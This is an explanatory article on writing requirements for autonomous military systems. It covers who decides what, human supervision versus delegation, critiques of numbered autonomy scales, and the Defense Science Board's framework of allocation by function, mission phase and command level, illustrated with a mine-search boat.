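# Defining human supervision and delegation of decisions in requirements for autonomous military systems

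## What the requirements have to decide

An autonomous military system is a machine or computer program that does part of a military task by itself, within limits that people set beforehand. Familiar examples include drones, robotic ground vehicles and unmanned boats. The term also covers software that plans routes for a fleet of aircraft or searches surveillance video for vehicles. Some systems carry weapons, but many do not.

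Requirements are written statements of what a system must do, and engineers need them before they can build it. For an ordinary truck or aircraft, they cover things like speed, range and payload. For an autonomous system, they must also cover who makes decisions such as choosing the route, pointing the camera, turning back in bad weather and, on an armed system, firing. A record of whether a person, the system or both make each decision is called a decision allocation.

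### Autonomy belongs to functions

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 Defense Science Board task force report for the US Department of Defense, defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". Because this definition applies to particular actions, an aircraft has no single level of autonomy. A drone can land itself while a person keeps control of its weapon, or steer between waypoints while a person points the camera. An order for "an autonomous aircraft" would therefore leave its designers guessing which actions to automate and which to leave to a person.

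The task force also wanted to dispel the idea that computers act uncontrolled. People supervise every autonomous system at some level, and a program can act only on the information it has, within the time it has to compute, using the algorithms its designers gave it.

Four years later, a second study, by the Defense Science Board (2016), based its definition of autonomy on the delegation of decisions. Under this definition, autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" that may then act within specific boundaries. This comes close to listing what requirements need to specify, namely which decision is delegated, to what entity, and within which boundaries.

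The 2016 study also distinguished automated systems, which follow fixed rules without deviation, from autonomous ones, which can put together different courses of action and choose among them. A drone that loses its radio link is automated in this sense if it always climbs to a set height and flies home along one stored route. It is autonomous if it weighs fuel, weather and known threats to choose its own route. The 2012 task force would have called both drones autonomous, since people have delegated the return flight to the machine in both cases. Its broader usage suits requirements better, because somebody has to decide on that delegation either way. The narrower distinction matters more to testers, who can predict the first drone's path exactly but the second's only roughly.

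### Supervision, collaboration and delegation

Three words describe most of the ways in which people and machines divide a task.

Supervision means that a person monitors what the system does and can approve, change or stop it. An operator supervises a drone when they watch it follow its planned route and can redirect it. Collaboration means that the person and the system work on the same task and depend on each other's output. For example, software marks possible vehicles in a video feed, an analyst picks out the ones that matter, and the software keeps the camera on those. Delegation means that a person with authority over a decision lets the system make it, within stated limits. A commander who lets a drone return to base on its own whenever it loses contact has delegated that decision.

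One function can involve more than one of these. An operator may supervise a landing that the computer has full authority to carry out.

Requirements must distinguish between two forms of supervision. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. If the operator doesn't respond, because they are distracted or the radio link has failed, a system under management by consent does nothing, while one under management by exception goes ahead. Waiting for consent could be fatal when a missile is seconds away, but acting without it could be unacceptable when the target might be a civilian car. Policy can also narrow the choice for weapons.

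Military writers more often speak of people being "in the loop" or "on the loop". Pilling's review for Australia's defence science organisation, *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (2015), explained the loop as the cycle of sensing, thinking and acting that a machine repeats. A person in the loop approves significant actions, usually decisions to target, engage or fire, as in management by consent. A person on the loop need not approve anything but should countermand a bad decision, as in management by exception. When the person is out of the loop, the system acts on its decisions without oversight.

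The phrases are too loose to serve as requirements. Pilling defined "supervised autonomy" as a system with a person "outside-the-loop" who monitors it and can override it, but elsewhere in the same glossary "outside-the-loop" means no oversight at all. The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force used "out-of-the-loop" differently, for the problem of an operator who is busy with another task and must suddenly find and fix a fault. That operator may have full authority over the machine but not be ready to use that authority. Two honest contractors could therefore build quite different systems under a contract that requires only "a human on the loop".

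### From mission need to test

The decision allocation has to be included in a series of documents and tasks that begins well before any software exists. An invented example shows the steps.

An army needs warning of bombs along a supply road. This mission need does not specify a machine. Planners then write a concept of operations, which describes who will use a system, how, and under what conditions. In this case, a small unmanned aircraft watches the road at night, two soldiers at a forward base receive its alerts, and a convoy commander decides whether to stop the trucks. This concept already outlines a first allocation of decisions.

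System requirements make the outline precise by specifying how soon an alert must reach the soldiers, whether the aircraft may change its own search pattern, and what it does when it loses contact. Engineers use these requirements to design the architecture, which defines the software and hardware parts and how they connect. If the aircraft must plan a new route after losing contact, the planning software has to run on board, with enough computing power and an up-to-date map. If a person on the ground must always approve the new route, the designers need a dependable radio link and a screen that shows why the software proposed it. The decision about who has authority therefore affects which processors and radios are needed, and it becomes expensive to reverse once the aircraft is in production.

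At the end of the chain, testers compare the finished system with its requirements. A requirement is testable if it specifies a situation to set up, something to observe or measure, and a line between pass and fail. "The operator shall maintain effective supervision of the aircraft" specifies none of these. A testable requirement would say, "When the aircraft proposes to leave its assigned search area, it shall stay inside the area until the operator approves, and shall continue its current search if no answer arrives within 30 seconds." The 30-second limit is arbitrary, but testers can stage that situation, withhold the answer and see what the aircraft does.

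A requirement that relies on an operator to stop a bad action should state how much time the operator has, what the screen shows, and how many other aircraft the operator is handling. Otherwise, testers may confirm that the stop button works without learning whether a tired soldier would press it in time.

Autonomy makes this model of testing harder to apply. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that traditional testers repeat a test, measure the response and compare it with a written specification. Software that reacts to its surroundings may respond differently on each run and still be working properly. The task force wanted testers to judge whether such a system reaches its mission goals, and to allow it several ways of reaching them. This also affects how to write the requirement. An aircraft required never to enter closed airspace can still adapt its path, and testers can check whether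 it complied. Requiring one exact path would prevent the adaptation the buyer is paying for.

### Choices nobody examined

The 2012 task force observed that engineers make many decisions during design that assign cognitive functions (mental work such as watching, planning and choosing) to either the computer or its operator. Each assignment involves a trade-off. A planning program may find the best answer for the situations its designers expected, then fail or need extra staff when something else happens. The task force found that "in many cases" designers had made these decisions implicitly, without examining what they would mean for users or for the costs of acquisition, maintenance and staffing.

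People may decide which tasks to leave to humans without realizing they have made a choice. A contractor who builds a control station around a stick and throttle has decided that a person will fly the aircraft. An office that buys a camera without software to sort its pictures has likewise decided that people will watch the video, probably in shifts.

The task force put much of the blame on how the Pentagon bought equipment. The formal milestones focused mainly on hardware, and developers often treated autonomy software as an afterthought. By the time they added it, the sensors, processors and radio links already on the vehicle might limit what it could do. The task force also said that program managers may not know how to specify autonomy software. It warned that making trade-offs without understanding their implications could lead to problems such as avoidable collateral damage, higher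 training costs and failures attributed to "human error".

The task force based these conclusions on briefings, site visits and a review of existing studies, so "many cases" is not a measured frequency. Its most detailed example is the drone programs of the 2000s.

Early US developers of unmanned aircraft set out to show that these aircraft could watch an area more persistently and at higher resolution than satellites, and for longer and more safely than manned aircraft. They designed them as remotely operated platforms, putting most of their effort into the aircraft and less into the control station, and giving only limited attention to autonomy. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the services rushed prototypes and development models to the front. According to the task force, no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it was fielded. Troops often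 first learned to use the systems in combat.

The military used its drones very well, and in ways nobody had planned. Arming surveillance drones let the aircraft that found a target also strike it, which the task force called essentially revolutionary. Planners had expected to need 20 orbits, each a continuous station in the air, but commanders came to want 85 around the clock. The original designers had given little thought to which cognitive functions a computer could take over, and when the systems proved brittle in new roles, the military usually added staff. The task force wrote that it became "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, the Air Force's term for 24 hours of coverage by one orbit. The Air Force declared the staffing of its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem.

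Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives the same figure of about 170 people for a patrol by the Predator or the Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drones. For the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, an Air Force spokesman gave a figure of about 260, including about 160 imagery analysts. He warned against comparing the figures directly because the aircraft can collect very different amounts of intelligence.

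Most of these people did not fly the aircraft. About a third of the staff behind Air Force drones processed what the sensors collected, and the task force counted nineteen analysts per orbit. (The two figures are consistent if nineteen analysts work at a time and three shifts cover the day.) On the Global Hawk, analysts made up more than 60 percent of the total. Delegating the flying to a computer would not have replaced any of them. With new wide-area cameras then arriving, the task force expected to need as many as 2,000 analysts per orbit under existing methods. Decisions about delegating image analysis may therefore affect staffing more than decisions about delegating flight.

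The task force estimated that shifting responsibility for take-off and landing from people to the aircraft could reduce 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs. It regarded automatic landing as proven technology that some military organisations already used. It also thought that one operator could manage several aircraft if the computer handled take-off, landing and navigation between waypoints, while a person still decided on weapons release. But it cautioned against what it called the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing everybody else's work, responsibilities and training.

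It is hard to say how much of the burden came from implicit allocation. Round-the-clock patrols need several shifts however capable the aircraft is, and a fourfold rise in expected orbits would have strained any service. The troops' inventiveness also added work that nobody writing requirements could have foreseen. Still, anyone who had asked in advance which decisions the crew needed to keep would surely have considered landing.

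The problem continued after the wars' busiest years. The Defense Science Board reported in 2016 that people operated the vast majority of the US military's robotic and unmanned vehicles by remote control. In 2018 the head of Air Force training complained that flying one unmanned aircraft took ten people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the Air Force had still not met its staffing goals for drone pilots and sensor operators by June 2020.

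The 2012 task force asked the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require system designs to explicitly address how people and systems interact and which decisions people delegate during a mission. It also proposed a framework for recording those choices while designers could still change them cheaply.

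## Scales of autonomy and their limits as requirements

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force meant its framework to replace the numbered scales that engineers and defence planners had used for decades to describe how autonomous a machine was or should be. A requirement for "level 6" autonomy omits most of what a designer needs to know, although such levels appeal to people who write requirements because they are short and look easy to check.

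### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a collection of papers for NATO policymakers, gave the ten levels in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
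2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person.
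10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. The levels below 5 differ in how much advice the computer gives. Above level 6, the person can no longer prevent the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether anyone is told about it. The scale therefore combines advice, permission and reporting in a single ranking. The numbers only give the order of the levels. As Williams and Scharre pointed out for scales of this type, level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and the gap between two levels has no defined size.

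If a contract requires a drone to operate at level 6, the designer knows that the operator must have a veto, but not which decisions it covers or how many seconds the operator has to use it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air defence system, for example, might collect and analyse radar data with almost no human help, recommend one response, and leave the firing to a person. The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, judging each choice mainly by its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

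Rating each function separately produces several numbers instead of one. Four functions with ten possible levels each give 10,000 combinations. Somebody also has to define what each level means for each function. Proud and colleagues did this for NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2003, using eight levels and four functions (observing, orienting, deciding and acting). In their scheme, which Williams and Scharre reproduced, a computer at level 3 for acting waits for approval. At level 4 it allows a preset time for a veto, and at level 5 the time depends on the context. Those descriptions come close to usable requirements, and they would be just as usable without the level numbers.

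### Level 4 of what?

Military programs wrote their own scales. The National Research Council reproduced two of them in *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a study of unmanned vehicles for the US Navy and Marine Corps.

The team behind the X-45, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, used four levels of autonomy. At level 1, manual operation, a person directs every mission function, although the aircraft still flies itself. Level 2 is management by consent, level 3 is management by exception, and level 4 is full autonomy. The definitions of levels 3 and 4 both say, in the same words, that the system acts when there is too little time for the operator to intervene and that it alerts the operator to its progress. At level 3, the operator can also override, change or cancel actions within defined time limits, and the system refers exceptions to the operator. The difference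 between the top two levels therefore depends on time limits that the scale does not give.

The Army's scale for Future Combat Systems, a program that included robotic ground vehicles, had ten levels. The lower levels started with simple remote control and moved on to following a planned path, avoiding hazards and crossing complex terrain. At levels 8 and 9, vehicles cooperated with one another. Level 10 was full autonomy, but one column of its entry specified planning and execution "with operator oversight", while the next described a mission accomplished with no supervision. A contractor could claim level 10 by satisfying either of these conflicting descriptions.

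Williams and Scharre collected several more scales, including one from the US Office of Naval Research, Clough's scale for unmanned aircraft, and one from a NATO industrial advisory group. The table shows that the same number can mean very different things on different scales.

| Scale | Range | What level 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | The computer suggests one action and a person does the rest |
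| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 1–4 | Full autonomy |
| Future Combat Systems | 1–10 | The vehicle follows a leader or a planned path, with operator help |
| Office of Naval Research | 1–6 | The system performs many activities under a person's general direction |
| Clough | 0–10 | The aircraft adapts to faults and unexpected events |
| NATO industrial group | 1–4 | The system learns and modifies its own rules, within fixed limits |

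No table can convert levels on one scale into levels on another, because the scales measure different things. Suppose a robotic truck crosses open country, detects obstacles and asks a soldier's permission before each detour. Its detours are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the truck might be at level 6 on the Army's scale, which covers detecting and avoiding objects. If engineers improve its sensors so that it can handle harder terrain, its Army level rises to 7 but its Sheridan and Verplank level stays at 5. If they instead let it detour without asking, its Sheridan and Verplank level rises by at least one, and its Army level may not change.

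According to the National Research Council, the confusion arose because each group defined its levels with a different focus and most groups tried to reduce several dimensions to a single scale.

### The two-axis measure

The council instead proposed separating mission complexity from degree of autonomy, which the scales had merged. Mission complexity is the number of things the whole system can do, whether a person or a computer does them. Examples include launching, responding to threats, following terrain, searching for targets and flying in formation. Degree of autonomy is roughly the percentage of the required capabilities that the system handles without direct, real-time human interaction.

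A thermostat shows why both are necessary. It is 100 percent autonomous but does one very simple job. A manned fighter is the opposite, with a highly complex mission and little automation beyond functions such as the autopilot.

The council then multiplied the two to get what it called mission autonomy:

mission autonomy = mission complexity × degree of autonomy

It put the product on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is a notional maximum. A system scores high only if it does many things and does most of them without a person.

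Multiplying complexity by autonomy loses information about both, as an invented example shows. Suppose planners score complexity from 1 to 10 and write autonomy as a fraction. An armed aircraft hunts mobile missile launchers over a defended city, a task with a complexity of 9. Its crew steers it, interprets the video, picks the targets and authorises each shot, so its autonomy is only 0.3. A small underwater vehicle maps a harbour floor along a fixed grid, a task with a complexity of 3. People do little except launch and recover it, so its autonomy is 0.9. Both products are 2.7, so the combined score doesn't show which system leaves more of the decisions to people.

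- Armed aircraft: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- Survey vehicle: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

The aircraft needs a full crew and a radio link that almost never fails, while the survey vehicle can work for hours out of contact. The score of 2.7 does not show these differences, or that one of the two systems carries weapons.

The number is also a poor target for an upgrade. If the buyer demands 3.6, the aircraft's makers can reach it by automating another tenth of its functions, since 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. The survey vehicle's makers would have to give it a harder mission, because even complete autonomy gives it only 3 × 1.0 = 3.0. The aircraft's extra tenth could be either landing or weapons release, and the product would be the same if each counts as one function among ten.

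The council did say that no single number can precisely characterise a system's autonomy, and it plotted the product against the complexity of the hardware and software rather than offering it as contract language. The two separate coordinates are more useful to a requirements writer than their product, though they also have unresolved problems. The council also labelled the autonomy axis as the percentage of time without operator intervention, which is a different quantity. A drone that cruises for 20 hours and needs a person for five minutes, to decide whether to fire, is more than 99 percent autonomous by time but 80 percent autonomous by function if firing is one of its five functions.

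### Vehicles along one line

The National Research Council plotted several vehicles of the day, including the Predator, the Global Hawk, the Fire Scout helicopter and some underwater craft, on its two axes. The vehicles fell close to a single trend line, with those on more complex missions being more autonomous. The council called the correlation almost 100 percent.

The council took the vehicles' closeness to the line as a sign that designers were not trading autonomy against cost or performance. If they had been, some vehicles should have ended up well off the line, with a demanding mission and plenty of human control, or a simple mission and almost none. The council suspected that the numbered scales contributed to this pattern, because a scale whose higher levels mean both harder tasks and less human involvement runs along the same diagonal. It thought development teams had probably chosen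 to link human control to mission difficulty without recognising that they were making a choice.

The plot is weak evidence for that conclusion. The council estimated the positions itself for a small group of vehicles, using only three grades of complexity and what it called crude definitions. It also noted elsewhere that complex surroundings, such as cities and forests, often require a high degree of autonomy because radio contact there is intermittent, so good designers who weighed every option might have ended up near the same line. Still, the suspicion is consistent with what the Defense Science Board heard seven years later about choices that designers had made implicitly.

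The council's remedy is sound even if it misread the plot. It wanted designers to compare amounts of autonomy in the same studies as range, endurance and stealth. They would judge each option by results such as the number of targets found, the vehicle's chance of survival and the total cost of ownership, then revise the concept of operations and the requirements and repeat the comparison. A modest vehicle with a lot of autonomy might be the best buy. More autonomy also shifts costs between subsystems, since it generally requires more computing and depends less on radio links.

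### The case for abandoning levels

By 2012 the Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to drop levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many of the studies the department had paid for and found them "not particularly helpful" to design. It had also seen the services, and even groups within one service, spend considerable time and money on competing definitions.

The task force objected mainly that levels direct attention to the computer. A program office with a deadline for reaching level 7 will work on the software functions that define level 7. It has less reason to ask whether the operator and the software can do the mission together, or whether the operator can tell from the screen that the aircraft is still pursuing the right priorities. According to the task force, such milestones produced brittle designs that needed extra people to fill the gaps and adapted poorly to new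 missions.

The task force also objected that a system can be at several levels at once, because each function has its own level of autonomy, and that the mix changes during the mission. A single level therefore can't accurately describe a vehicle or a whole flight.

According to the task force, this was partly a misreading of Sheridan, who had wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment. Later planners treated his levels as successive stages of development, each harder to build than the last, and wrote roadmaps that progressed through them. The highest level, full autonomy, also added to commanders' fear of uncontrolled machines.

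The argument about simultaneous levels rules out assigning a single level to a whole vehicle. It is a much weaker objection to the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, who had given each function its own level twelve years earlier. A requirement that an aircraft wait for approval before it leaves its search area in effect applies a level to one decision. The claim about brittle designs is harder to assess, because the task force did not compare programs that used levels with programs that didn't, and the rushed wartime deployments could have caused some of the same problems.

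The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber, in a reply to his paper, that models which set a level of autonomy for each function may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real life. A designer should therefore be wary of choosing a level because a model predicts a certain workload or degree of awareness, which only trials with operators can establish.

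The framework that the task force offered instead allocates decisions by function, mission phase and command level.

### Levels as a shared vocabulary

The best argument for levels of autonomy is that buyers and suppliers need a shared vocabulary. Williams and Scharre wrote that simple scales give policymakers a reasonable idea of what autonomy involves and fit easily into policy and legal guidance, but are too ambiguous for engineering.

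The most thorough attempt to define levels of autonomy precisely was the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2004) records that a working group of US federal agencies set out to define both the levels and the terms around them. The work had a customer in Future Combat Systems, for which *Terminology for Specifying the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (Huang, 2004) added a set of terms.

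ALFUS has three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the human interface, meaning how much the system depends on people. Evaluators break a mission into subtasks, score each one on all three axes, then weight and average the scores to rate the whole mission. This is far more careful than choosing a single level from a list. But averaging lets a high score on one subtask make up for a low score on another, so the total can hide a very important subtask that is handled poorly. A buyer would learn more from the scores for individual subtasks.

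Yamada and Schaefer (2025) repeated the complaint about vocabulary in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*. They wrote that vendors call anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system "autonomous", and that the government can't make informed purchases without shared definitions. Both work for companies that sell autonomy to the Pentagon (Booz Allen and Shield AI), and they declared that interest. They asked for common terms and a standard layer for messages between systems, much as USB gave computer makers a common plug, but they did not ask for numbered levels. That seems right, because a glossary can define "management by consent" without placing it on a scale.

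Levels of autonomy still appear in the standards of 2025 and 2026, mostly in those peripheral to military work. The engineering society SAE International reaffirmed its *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* in 2019 and "stabilized" it in June 2025, which keeps it in effect but ends regular reviews. NIST, the US standards institute that edited ALFUS, has marked its page on the framework, *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010), as no longer updated.

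Newer work applies levels more narrowly. BSI's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* (2026), a draft the British standards body published in May, covers uncrewed aircraft in general, not specifically military ones. As its title indicates, it grades flight control subsystems rather than the whole aircraft, which avoids the task force's strongest objection. It is hard to tell whether any current military contract still requires a numbered level, since armed forces seldom publish their detailed system requirements.

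## Allocating decisions by function, mission phase and command level

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force wanted designers to examine a system by the command level of its users, the phase of the mission, and the performance trade-offs of shifting work to a computer. It called this a "candidate" framework and expected the Pentagon to refine it. Program managers would apply the framework while writing requirements and again at design reviews, so that reviewers could see who makes each decision before approving a design.

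Suppose a navy needs to search a shipping channel for mines on the seabed. An uncrewed boat tows a sonar, which builds pictures of the bottom from sound echoes. An operator on a ship some miles away watches the boat, a team leader plans the work of three such boats, and a mission commander decides when merchant ships may use the channel. The task force thought mine clearing particularly well suited to uncrewed maritime vehicles, although congested waters still caused difficulty.

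### Three command levels

*Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012) describes a framework that divides functions by command level. The vehicle operator, at the lowest level, controls the vehicle's movement, sensors and communications, and monitors its condition. The team leader plans the mission, changes the plan when necessary and coordinates several vehicles. The mission commander, helped by intelligence analysts and other staff, assesses the situation across the whole area, plans for it and prepares for contingencies. People, computers or a mix of the two perform each of these functions. Moving a function from a person to a computer affects the system's performance, its cost and the number of people it needs.

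Computers can do different work at each command level. For the operator, software turns a list of waypoints into a path and steering commands, keeps a sensor pointed at a target, and converts raw sensor data into tracks. For the team leader, it can suggest several courses of action, monitor the chosen one and warn of a failure before it happens. A mission commander may have to match dozens of vehicles, each with a choice of sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. According to the Defense Science Board, staffs often did this largely by hand, although optimisation software suits the problem.

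A list of functions by command level therefore also shows where people still do everything themselves. The task force found that the military had used autonomy most in vehicle control, so a buyer who thinks only about vehicles will miss most of those places. Even in vehicle control it saw waste, because two soldiers often operated one small drone, one flying it while the other watched raw video. The task force thought existing software would let a single part-time operator run several drones by specifying what kind of object to look for and where. The software would plan the flight paths from the terrain, the drone's performance and the camera's field of view, then alert the operator when it found something. Laptops of the time had enough processing power for this. But an operator who assigns search areas to several drones does part of a team leader's job, so the requirements would have to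 change at both the operator and team leader levels.

More autonomy in one place also creates more need for coordination elsewhere. If the mine-search boat is allowed to change its own search pattern, the team leader, who planned the other two boats' routes around the original pattern, needs to know about any change quickly. A requirement that only assigns the pattern to "the system" leaves out that notification. Murphy and Shields also warned of gaps between responsibility and authority, such as when an operator would be blamed for a collision but has no way to override the steering.

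The task force also wanted test environments to include indirect users at every relevant command level as well as the person at the controls. For the boat, that would mean including a team leader and a commander's staff in the trial and checking whether they learned of the new pattern in time to use it.

### Mission phases and interruptions

Allocations can also change during a mission. The Defense Science Board divided a typical mission into initiation, implementation and termination, which for the boat are launch, search and recovery. During initiation, software can plan routes and prepare for contingencies, and people can specify which decisions they are delegating and within what bounds. During implementation, software can follow the route, detect failed actions or obsolete parts of the plan, and replan. During termination, software can sort the collected data and return the vehicle.

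Disruptions such as bad weather, a damaged sensor or a new target can occur in any phase. The task force expected people and computers to exchange roles in response, depending on how complex the surroundings were and how quickly they had to act.

An allocation table for the boat might look like this. "Both" means the system and a person share the decision in the way stated.

| Decision | Launch | Search | Recovery |
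|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and avoid other vessels | Operator | System | Operator |
| Choose the search pattern | Both: system proposes, team leader approves | System | Both: system lists gaps, team leader plans the next trip |
| Judge whether a sonar contact may be a mine | Team leader, who sets what the system must mark | Both: system marks contacts, operator judges them | Operator, from the full recording |
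| Break off the current task | Operator | Both: system proposes, operator approves | Operator |
| Move the boat to another area | Mission commander | Team leader | Mission commander |
| Open the channel to ships | Mission commander | Mission commander | Mission commander |

Most of the entries depend on how long a decision can wait and how much harm a mistake would do. In open water the system steers, because a vessel on a collision course leaves little time to consult anybody. The mission commander decides throughout whether to open the channel, because that decision can wait an hour and a mistake could sink a ship. The system decides alone in only two of the eighteen cells.

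A reviewer should probably question the two cells in which the operator steers, and with the choice set out in a table, someone at least has to defend it. The crowded harbour is a reason to keep a person in control, but the task force found that most work on autonomy had gone into the routine middle of missions and neglected their beginnings and ends.

Now suppose the radio link fails during the search. The cell for breaking off the task has to change:

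- **Link working:** the system proposes to break off, and the operator approves.
- **Link lost for more than ten minutes:** the system decides.

Without the change, a boat with a failing engine would propose to return, receive no answer and keep searching. The team leader would approve the change before launch, when people set the bounds on what the boat may do by itself. Such a delegation needs careful wording, because "link lost" can mean several things.

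The cell for judging sonar contacts does not have to change. The operator can't see the contacts while the link is down, but a mine on the seabed will normally still be there when the recording arrives, so the boat can store its marks and continue. The designers would need another entry for a link failure during launch or recovery, when the operator would be steering, perhaps requiring the boat to stop and hold its position.

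### Five trades

The third part of the framework concerns the side effects of adding autonomy. According to the Defense Science Board, autonomy expands what a system can do, but neglecting any of five trade-offs can undo that gain.

| Trade | What designers balance | Unintended consequence | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimality and resilience | The system becomes brittle | It needs more staff or training than promised |
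| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | The system stays locked into a wrong plan | Hasty replanning misses important constraints |
| Impact | Centralised and distributed action | Coordination becomes expensive | People micromanage the vehicles or underuse them |
| Perspectives | Local and global views | People receive too much data and decide slowly | People struggle to find the events that matter |
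| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Collaboration and coordination break down | Units shift risk or blame to one another |

(A summary list in the task force's report switches the descriptions of impact and perspectives. The table follows the longer discussion, which is consistent.)

For the boat, an optimal search pattern covers every strip of seabed once, in the shortest time, but it is optimal only for the conditions its designers modelled. If fishing boats anchor in the channel and block two strips, a pattern with no overlap and no spare time leaves gaps in the search. A more resilient pattern overlaps its strips, but it takes longer every night, even when nothing goes wrong.

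The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness concerns how much the software checks while it works. It can save computing power by assuming that the current has not changed since launch. If the current has turned, the sonar may drift off its track while the boat reports that all is going to plan. The task force proposed software that represents the purpose of the plan well enough to detect when progress has departed from it, and that then devotes more computing power to the problem.

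Three boats that each replan for themselves will react quickly, but two may search the same strip. Sending every change through the team leader makes duplication less likely but creates a bottleneck. Centralising also depends on communications. The task force cited stealth missions as a case where a vehicle may need more autonomy on board.

Operators have to divide their attention between local and global views. A close sonar picture may show that an object is shaped like a mine, but the operator needs the wider chart to see that it lies among forty similar objects dumped near an old pier. An operator who has to assemble the wider view from dozens of close pictures will work slowly and make mistakes.

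Short-term and long-term goals conflict when the boat is low on fuel with one strip left. Finishing the strip serves tonight's task, while turning back protects a boat the navy needs tomorrow. A good allocation specifies who chooses between them. The task force thought that allocating such decisions well would build trust, because people could attend to the mission instead of managing the vehicle.

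It illustrated the trades with drones used in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly the Predator. Its examples for fitness were the unplanned growth in patrols and the large staff behind each one. When a new capability works well, commanders tend to use it near its limits, which leaves no slack for surprises. For perspectives, it reported that the extra data from the Predator had increased the number of analysts needed by 30 percent, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Its example for responsibility was the savings it expected from automatic take-off and landing.

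The task force cited no source for the figures on analysts and soldiers, and 5 percent need not be a bad result, since a soldier doesn't need nine hours of footage of an empty road. The landing example has little to do with short-term and long-term goals, and looks more like a delegation that nobody had considered. The Predator case shows that the trades can be used to organise an account of what went wrong, but not that a designer who had considered them in the 1990s would have predicted any of it.

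The trades probably draw partly on academic work of the same period. Hoffman and Woods (2011), in *Beyond Simon's Slice*, proposed five fundamental trade-offs that limit how well people and intelligent machines perform together. Woods was also a member of the task force.

### The substitution myth

The allocation table doesn't show that changing an entry from "operator" to "system" also changes other people's work. The task force warned against the substitution myth, the belief that a system can take over a person's job while everyone else's work stays the same. *Substitution myth*, a robotics teaching page from Robotics Through Science Fiction, attributes the term to the cognitive scientists David Woods and Eric Hollnagel. It compares the mistake to buying a car on a tight budget and forgetting about insurance and fuel.

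An operator might watch all ten hours of the boat's sonar pictures from each trip to find mine-like shapes. If the navy installs software that marks 300 suspicious contacts per trip, and the operator needs two minutes to check each, the checking also takes ten hours. Better software that marks only 60 would reduce this to two hours, but the navy would then need someone to find out what the software had missed and someone to retune it for a muddier seabed. Operators who rarely look at unmarked pictures may also get worse at reading them, even though the commander relies on them to catch the software's errors.

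In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) listed three myths about military automation: that it reduces the need for people, that operators need less training, and that it reduces errors. They argued that in practice operators take on the extra work of monitoring the automation. A program could easily base its budget on any of these myths, and the mistake would be expensive.

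Engineers have long allocated tasks with lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) made the deeper objection that dividing up "who does what" can't work because automation changes the nature of people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

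This objection is a problem for allocation tables, because they record who does what. It is right about the effects of automation but goes too far if it means that the tables are useless. Somebody still has to tell the contractor whether the boat may turn back without permission, and a shared understanding of good teamwork won't settle that. But whenever a decision moves to the system, the designers should also write down what new work this creates, who does it and how long it takes.

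Systems engineers have tried to build this supervising work into their models. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* criticised current model-based engineering, in which designers plan a system through linked diagrams and data, because it lets them replace a person with a machine without adding any supervision. The paper offered a template that includes the supervising work whenever a machine takes over a task, and designers can apply it to existing systems or to options for new ones. For the boat, the template would show the ten hours of checking before the navy promised to cut the operator's job.

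*Function allocation in complex systems* argued that the people who commission and sponsor a system should take part in these choices alongside its designers and users. This supports allocating decisions early, while the buyer is still writing requirements. A contractor can estimate how many contacts the software will mark, but only the navy can decide whether to keep a second operator aboard to check them.

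### A rule for choosing

A design team can complete the allocation table, consider all five trades and still not know which allocation is best, because the task force supplied no weights, thresholds or order of priority. It did not say how much resilience justifies a slower search, or when coordination becomes too great a burden. Several of its warning signs, such as unexpected staffing and surprising breakdowns, would usually appear only after the system was in service. Murphy and Shields recommended creating new methods for quantifying design trades, the burden of coordination and resilience, which implies that designers lacked good ones.

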